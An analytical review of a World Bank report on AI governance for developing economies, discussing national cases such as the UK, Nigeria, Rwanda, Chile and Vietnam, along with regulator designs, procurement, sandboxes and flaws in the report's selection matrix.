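The UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, do research and share information. At the summit where the government announced it, leading AI companies made a voluntary agreement to let governments test their models before release. By April 2024 the institute had access mostly to models that were already public, and only London-based Google DeepMind had offered some form of access before release. Appaya and Ng conclude that such an institute may need the support of mandatory transparency and audit requirements. They also cite a recommendation by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that the AI Safety Institute should have legal power to demand access and that it and other regulators should be able to block unsafe models.

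Access has improved since then. The institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its full release that December. The companies cooperated without any new law, which is some evidence against the report's pessimism.

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and directed it towards threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Ministers had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Parliament had passed none by the end of 2025, and the institute still needed companies' consent to test their models. A developer could withdraw that consent or allow too little time for meaningful tests. Poorer countries are even less able to insist on testing, since they have neither the testing staff nor a major AI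 laboratory in the capital. Most would do better to read the British results than to build their own institutes.

### Nigeria and Rwanda: strategies built on older laws

Nigeria's draft national AI strategy, published in August 2024, proposes many new bodies, principles and frameworks. One pillar calls for an ethics commission, national ethical principles and a framework for assessing AI projects. Another calls for a regulatory body, national AI principles, a policy framework and a risk management framework. Some of these overlap, and the annex gives no costs or order of priority. A government with few specialists could spend years setting up the bodies before any of them examined an AI system.

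Appaya and Ng write that Nigeria "currently has not proposed any AI legislation". This appears to be wrong. In late 2023, a member of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to control the use of AI technology. The error may have come from the passage linked in the footnote, by the law firm White & Case, which begins "There is currently no specific" and seems to describe laws in force, not bills. The difference matters to a company planning to invest in Nigeria, although members' bills often don't become law. The broader digital economy bill, which would let regulators set rules for AI according to risk, has government support and a better chance of passing.

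Until parliament passes an AI law, Nigeria depends on laws written for other purposes. The annex lists six laws and sets of rules, covering cybercrime, data protection, automated financial advice, consumer protection, copyright and communications. Some of their applications to AI are speculative. For example, commentators have suggested that the Cybercrimes Act of 2015, which bans identity theft and impersonation, could be used against deepfakes, but Appaya and Ng cite no prosecution.

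At least one of the six laws is clearly enforceable against a large technology company. In July 2024, Nigeria's competition and consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million over its handling of Nigerians' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. The case, which is missing from the annex, concerned WhatsApp's privacy policy rather than AI, but it is better evidence of what Nigeria can do than anything in the strategy.

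Rwanda adopted its national AI policy in 2023. The technology ministry and the utilities regulator led the work, with support from a German aid programme and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. The policy makes the regulator responsible for putting Rwanda's guidelines on ethical AI into practice and calls for more training for regulators. A 2021 data protection law, a 2016 communications law and a 2018 cybercrime law support the guidelines. Appaya and Ng say these laws "could apply" to AI systems but give no example of anyone applying them, so the case shows only that Rwanda has the policy and the laws. Adopting them is still a sensible way for a poor country to begin.

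Both countries also depend on decisions made elsewhere. GIGA, a German research institute, observes that African countries try to stay neutral between the United States and China, and warns that American deregulation could give China more influence over international AI policy. Nigeria's strategy recommends the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In July 2025, the American action plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from that framework. Nigeria can keep using the old version, and probably should if it finds it useful, but it will have to maintain that version itself.

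### Chile: what UNESCO recommended and what followed

In the main text, Appaya and Ng use Chile, which is not one of the ten cases, as their example of international advice that changed national policy. The advice came through UNESCO's readiness assessment, which has three stages: a diagnosis of the country's situation, a roadmap drawn up with people from outside government, and recommendations for a national strategy. Chile's science ministry led the process with support from the economy and education ministries.

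The report presents both the revised policy and the AI bill of May 2024 as results of the assessment. The link is clearer for the policy, since updating it was one of the assessment's ten recommendations. None of the ten was for a general AI law. The closest was for "multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance" of AI regulation, and others covered sandboxes, procurement rules and better statistics. The bill's four risk levels, from unacceptable to "no evident risk", look much more like the EU AI Act than like UNESCO's advice. The science ministry may have used the assessment to win support for things it already wanted to do, which would be a real benefit but a smaller one than the report implies.

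UNESCO's first recommendation to Chile was to speed up legislation on personal data and cybersecurity. Chile published its cybersecurity act in April 2024 and its new data protection act that December, with the data rules due to apply from 1 December 2026. UNESCO deserves only part of the credit, because the data protection bill had been in Congress since 2017. The Chamber of Deputies passed the AI bill in October 2025, but it was still in the Senate when a new president took office in March 2026.

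### Developing economies that have passed AI laws

Other developing economies passed AI laws while Brazil and Chile were still debating theirs. El Salvador passed a law in February 2025 that aims mainly to attract AI developers and creates a national agency to promote the technology. Kazakhstan's president signed a broader law in November 2025. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans some manipulative uses and requires labels on synthetic content. Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. It also sorts systems by risk, with the strictest duties for high-risk systems, and provides for sandboxes and a national fund for AI development.

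These laws partly support the report's conclusions. Appaya and Ng suggest that countries with little AI development may want to start with good data governance, and all three countries had a data protection law before they passed an AI law, although Vietnam's was less than six months old. All three are middle-income countries, so there is still no evidence from them that a general AI law is practical for a low-income country. The risk levels in Kazakhstan's and Vietnam's laws suggest that the EU's model is attractive despite the report's warning against copying it, though both countries changed it considerably, as Appaya and Ng advised.

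The report is less accurate about how long horizontal laws take. It describes them as slow and expensive to write, but Vietnam went from a published draft to a law in about three months. Brazil, which is richer and has a more experienced data protection authority, has spent more than three years on its bill. Politics probably explains the difference. Vietnam has one legal party, El Salvador's president has an overwhelming majority in the legislature, and Kazakhstan's parliament rarely resists its president. Brazil's government has to bargain with two independent legislative chambers, as well as publishers and technology companies. An official estimating how long a law will take would therefore need to consider the legislature as well as the ministry's budget.

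Passing a law quickly also leaves work for later. Vietnam's law leaves much of the detail to government decrees, so officials still have to decide exactly what companies must do. AI systems that were already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance. It won't be clear until then whether Vietnam's regulators can enforce the law.

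## How should a government with few staff and little money choose?

Appaya and Ng describe five disadvantages that developing economies face in governing AI. Many lack reliable electricity, fast internet and affordable computing power, so they rent foreign cloud services that can be expensive and hard to leave. Their ministries have few people who understand the technology. Some have no data protection or competition law to extend to AI. They have little influence over technical standards, and their markets are often too small for a foreign developer to care much about their rules.

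### Laws without enforcers

A lack of enforcement now looks like a bigger problem than a lack of laws. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, almost all of the 121 economies in one of its databases have a data protection law. In 43 of them, the law requires organisations to tell people when they are subject to an automated decision. The database doesn't cover every country and may leave out some of the poorest, but most developing economies probably have a law to build on.

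Many of the authorities that enforce these laws are short of money. In a World Bank survey, 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries. The gap is probably real, because agencies in rich and poor countries alike have a reason to ask for more money. The Bank assessed data protection rules in 53 economies in 2025 and found that enforcement in every income group fell short of the minimum it considers necessary, even where the law was sound.

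A broad AI law can require many staff. The EU's AI Office has around 140 people, according to *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, an article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine. Member states had until August 2025 to set up their own enforcement, yet only eight of the 27 had formally designated the bodies responsible. A low-income country that copied the EU AI Act would need similar offices but have far fewer people to staff them.

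### Standards that other countries write

Governments can take part in writing technical standards, but most participants are technical staff from industry, typically sponsored by a handful of large companies in rich countries. Appaya and Ng report that, among the important standards bodies for information technology, only the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, explicitly provides for participation by developing countries. Even if a small ministry took part, it would struggle to keep up, since the World Bank counts more than 800 AI standards that are published or in development.

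Three of the main standards bodies, including the ITU, promised in December 2025 to pay more attention to human rights and to involve a wider range of people. That may help, but a ministry still has to spare an expert for years of meetings to take part. Many developing countries are also missing from other negotiations. The Bank found that 118 countries, most of them developing, belonged to none of the seven major AI governance initiatives it examined outside the UN system.

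A country can use standards that it had no part in writing. Peru, for example, requires public bodies that use AI to apply technical standards when they design their security controls. Using existing standards is much cheaper than drafting new ones, and it gives officials specific requirements to give suppliers. But a foreign standard may test the wrong thing. For example, a speech recognition system may pass every test in English and Spanish but work poorly for many people in a country where most speak neither.

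### Three designs for a regulator

Appaya and Ng give three options for enforcing AI rules, which they adapted from an academic paper on how EU countries might enforce the AI Act.

A government can create a new agency. It would have its own budget and could hire AI specialists, but it would take a lot of time and money to set up, and its staff would know less about banking or medicine than the existing regulators in those fields.

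The government can instead give the job to existing regulators, such as those for banking, telecoms or data protection. They know their industries and can judge an AI system in the setting where people use it. But they may argue over which of them is responsible, and they tend to look for problems they already know. A bank supervisor might check whether a lending model predicts defaults accurately, but not whether it turns down women more often than men with the same income.

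The remaining design is a centre of expertise inside an existing authority. It brings together specialists from different fields, permanently or for a single case. Appaya and Ng warn that these specialists are hard to recruit and that few countries have tried this design.

"Global Trends in AI Governance" doesn't recommend any of the three options. For a government with few staff, the centre of expertise looks best because specialists are its scarcest resource. Suppose a country has six regulators and can afford three AI specialists. If each specialist joins a different regulator, three regulators have none. If all three work in one centre, they can help whichever regulator has the most urgent case. The World Bank now suggests similar common hubs of AI expertise, because building a team inside every regulator may not be feasible. It cites research by the Alan Turing Institute showing that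 even British regulators lack AI skills and coordinate poorly.

A centre would still need to offer decent pay, since its specialists could earn more at a bank or abroad. It would also need clear legal authority to see the other regulators' files, or it would have to keep asking for permission.

### Buying AI on better terms

Appaya and Ng want governments to use their spending on AI to influence suppliers. Their main example is the US guidance on buying AI that followed the 2023 executive order. They also list ten guidelines from the World Economic Forum. Two are especially useful for a small ministry. The first is to describe the problem and let suppliers propose solutions, and the second is to check early whether the necessary data exist.

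The American example needs some caution because the US government buys so much that a supplier may redesign a product to keep its business. No supplier will do that for a country that buys one system every few years. Even without a new AI law, though, a small buyer can set conditions on its own purchase or refuse to buy.

The World Bank's 2026 report describes a government AI system that denied a 67-year-old widow the subsidised grain she was legally entitled to, because it confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and civil society groups later found thousands of similar exclusions. A better contract could have required the supplier to test the system on local names before launch, open its code and data to auditors, and fix errors within a set time. The ministry could also have had an official check every refusal before it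 took effect.

Procurement covers only what the government buys, so it doesn't help a person turned down by a private lender's software. Writing and enforcing a good contract also takes skill, though far less than supervising a whole industry. A government with little money should probably start with procurement, because its own systems can do the most harm to people who depend on public services.

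### The report's method for choosing

Appaya and Ng ask policymakers to assess five factors before choosing an instrument: their policy priorities, the maturity of the country's AI industry, its existing laws and regulators, its public resources, and the groups with a stake in the outcome. They rate each instrument on the last four factors, omitting priorities because those differ by country. The table below summarizes their ratings on three of these four.

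| Instrument | Market it suits | Legal basis | Public resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ethical codes | Strong industry with established firms | None | Few |
| International agreements | Any | None at first | Minimal to join, more to apply |
| National principles | Any | None | Varies; high if they need new institutions |
| Technical standards | Mature, with technical capacity | None | Varies; high for a new standards body |
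| Regulatory sandboxes | More developed, with active firms | Power to adjust firms' obligations | Substantial |
| New horizontal law | Clear gap in regulation | New law | Substantial |
| Existing laws | Established firms used to complying | Robust existing laws | Enough to update laws and train each regulator |
| Targeted laws | Clear, specific uses | New law | Varies greatly |

The ratings for stakeholders are less helpful. Most of them call for trust, cooperation or engagement, which every instrument needs to some extent.

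A printing error in Table 7 of the original report puts regulatory sandboxes under the heading "Industry self-governance" and repeats that heading above new, existing and targeted laws. A hurried reader could mistake a horizontal AI law for a form of self-regulation. Table 1 has the right headings. The text introducing Table 7 also cites the wrong sections for background.

The matrix is part of a longer process. The figure illustrating this process lists eleven steps, although its numbering runs to twelve. Policymakers define and rank their objectives. They assess the AI industry, existing laws and public resources, and identify the risks. They select instruments, consult the public and companies, coordinate with other countries, and then implement the rules and monitor the results. These steps are reasonable, but the report gives no cost or time limit for any of them and doesn't show which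 ones a ministry with three people working on the subject could shorten.

Appaya and Ng also give six "dimensions" of good design: rules should be proportionate to risk, build trustworthiness in from the start, put people first, adapt over time, rest on evidence and fit the setting where people use the system. Proportionality is the most useful for a small regulator because it justifies leaving most systems alone.

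### An invented example

This example uses an invented low-income country with eight million people, a data protection law and a regulator with twelve staff. Most of its few AI firms adapt foreign models. The agriculture ministry wants to buy a system to screen applications for farm subsidies, and several lenders already use foreign software to score borrowers from their phone records.

Most of the instruments in the matrix are ruled out. Private codes need a strong industry, and technical standards need a mature market. Sandboxes and a horizontal law take substantial resources. Relying on existing laws looks doubtful, because it requires robust laws and established firms that are used to complying with them. International agreements and national principles suit a market of any size and cost little. A targeted law on credit scoring or subsidy screening might also work, since both are clear,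 specific uses.

The country therefore ends up with two kinds of soft law and perhaps one narrow statute. But Appaya and Ng write elsewhere that international agreements are not "standalone regulatory interventions", and that national principles need mandatory transparency requirements behind them. A government that skipped the statute would still be following the matrix, but its policy would be one that Appaya and Ng consider inadequate. The matrix rates each instrument separately, while the report's best advice is about how to combine them.

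The low rating for existing laws is the most misleading. It conflicts with the report's advice to start with good data governance, since this country already has a data governance law and a regulator. The World Bank also gives several examples of developing countries acting under existing laws. In 2023, Senegal's data protection authority refused to let a company monitor its employees with facial recognition, and Kenya's data protection authority suspended Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises for digital identification. In January 2026, the Philippines used a 2012 cybercrime law to block the chatbot Grok because people were making sexual images with it without consent. It lifted the block five days later, after the developer, xAI, added safeguards. Worldcoin and Grok were foreign products, so these authorities could act without a mature domestic AI industry.

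This approach has limits. Italy's data protection authority fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million, and the company has neither paid nor deleted the data. A regulator has the most influence over companies that want to keep operating in its country, and a company can leave a country of eight million people more easily than it can leave the Philippines.

The hypothetical government could begin with the subsidy system, because it controls that purchase. The contract would require tests on local data, and the ministry would have an official review refusals. The data protection regulator would publish guidance for lenders on automated decisions, and parliament could add a short law requiring lenders to tell applicants when software has scored them and to offer human review. Joining the main international agreements would cost little, and the government could take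 its national principles from them.

A rough calculation shows why the government should wait before passing a horizontal law. If an investigation took two people three months, the twelve staff could finish 24 a year by doing nothing else. If a new law required annual reviews of 300 high-risk systems, and each review took as much work as an investigation, the regulator could complete only 8% of them. The government could hire more people, but it should do so before it passes the law.

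### Are sandboxes for young markets or mature ones?

The report contradicts itself about regulatory sandboxes. Table 1 describes them as "particularly suited for nascent AI ecosystems with limited capacity". Table 7 calls them relevant to "more developed AI markets with active players". Our invented country has a young market and limited capacity, so a sandbox would suit it according to Table 1 but not according to Table 7.

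Tables 1 and 7 probably differ because they refer to different people's capacity. Table 1 reflects young firms' need for guidance, while Table 7 reflects the need for staff at the regulator to give it and for enough firms with products to test. A sandbox therefore makes sense where young firms need help and the regulator has the capacity to give it. In many low-income countries, firms need the help but the regulator can't provide it.

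Later evidence strengthens the case for sandboxes a little. The World Bank cites an analysis of six AI sandboxes, in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand, that found them most useful for learning and building capacity. If so, inexperienced regulators may gain more from a sandbox than expert regulators would. Rwanda's inclusion shows that a low-income country can set one up. But running a sandbox takes expertise that many regulators are still developing, and a regulator that is too passive may let companies shape the rules. Experience in financial technology suggests that a sandbox costs from about $25,000 to more than $1 million to operate, so a small one may be affordable.

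Before paying for a sandbox, the hypothetical regulator could try something cheaper, such as answering firms' questions one afternoon a week. If the same question kept coming up and only a trial could settle it, a short sandbox on that question might be worth the money. Neighbouring countries could also share a sandbox, as the EU AI Act allows member states to do.

### Other guides and the World Bank's later papers

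The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation That Enables Innovation* is a guide for the same kind of government. It draws on the institute's work with leaders in more than 45 countries, which makes its advice worth having, although the institute is also describing its own work. Like the World Bank report, it warns against copying another country's rules. It has five steps instead of eleven, and the institute acknowledges that they resemble well-established approaches to regulation. A shorter process suits a small team, but such a team most needs to know what to do first.

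The World Bank answers this question more clearly in its 2026 report than it did in 2024. The newer report describes a cycle in which governments survey their existing laws, find the gaps, extend old rules or write new ones, build the capacity to enforce and comply with them, and monitor the results. Countries with strong regulators can manage most of the cycle, while those with weak regulators should concentrate on using existing laws, identifying their gaps, and adopting international voluntary standards.

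This advice conflicts with two ratings in the 2024 matrix, which listed existing laws as suitable only for markets with established firms, and standards only for mature markets. The conflict over standards arises mostly because the matrix is about writing them, while the newer advice is about using them. On existing laws, the cases from Senegal, Kenya and the Philippines suggest that the newer advice is better.

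Appaya and Ng promised further papers on the prerequisites for AI, on writing a national strategy and on institutions. The strategy paper appears to be the World Bank's *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook published in June, three months after a briefing note for decision makers. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), published in November, covers four prerequisites: connectivity, computing power, data that fit the local context, and skills. Both help a government decide what it needs before it can use AI well, which is a separate question from which rules its regulator can enforce.

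The paper on institutions is harder to identify. The closest match is the 2026 report's chapter on regulation, which covers regulators' budgets and shared expertise and is followed by a short section on coordinating fragmented government bodies. In May 2026 IFC, the Bank Group's private-sector arm, published *Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Investment in Emerging Markets*, a handbook that also discusses procurement and institutional capacity, but mainly as ways to attract investment. An official with time for only one of these should read the chapter on regulation, preferably before using the 2024 matrix.
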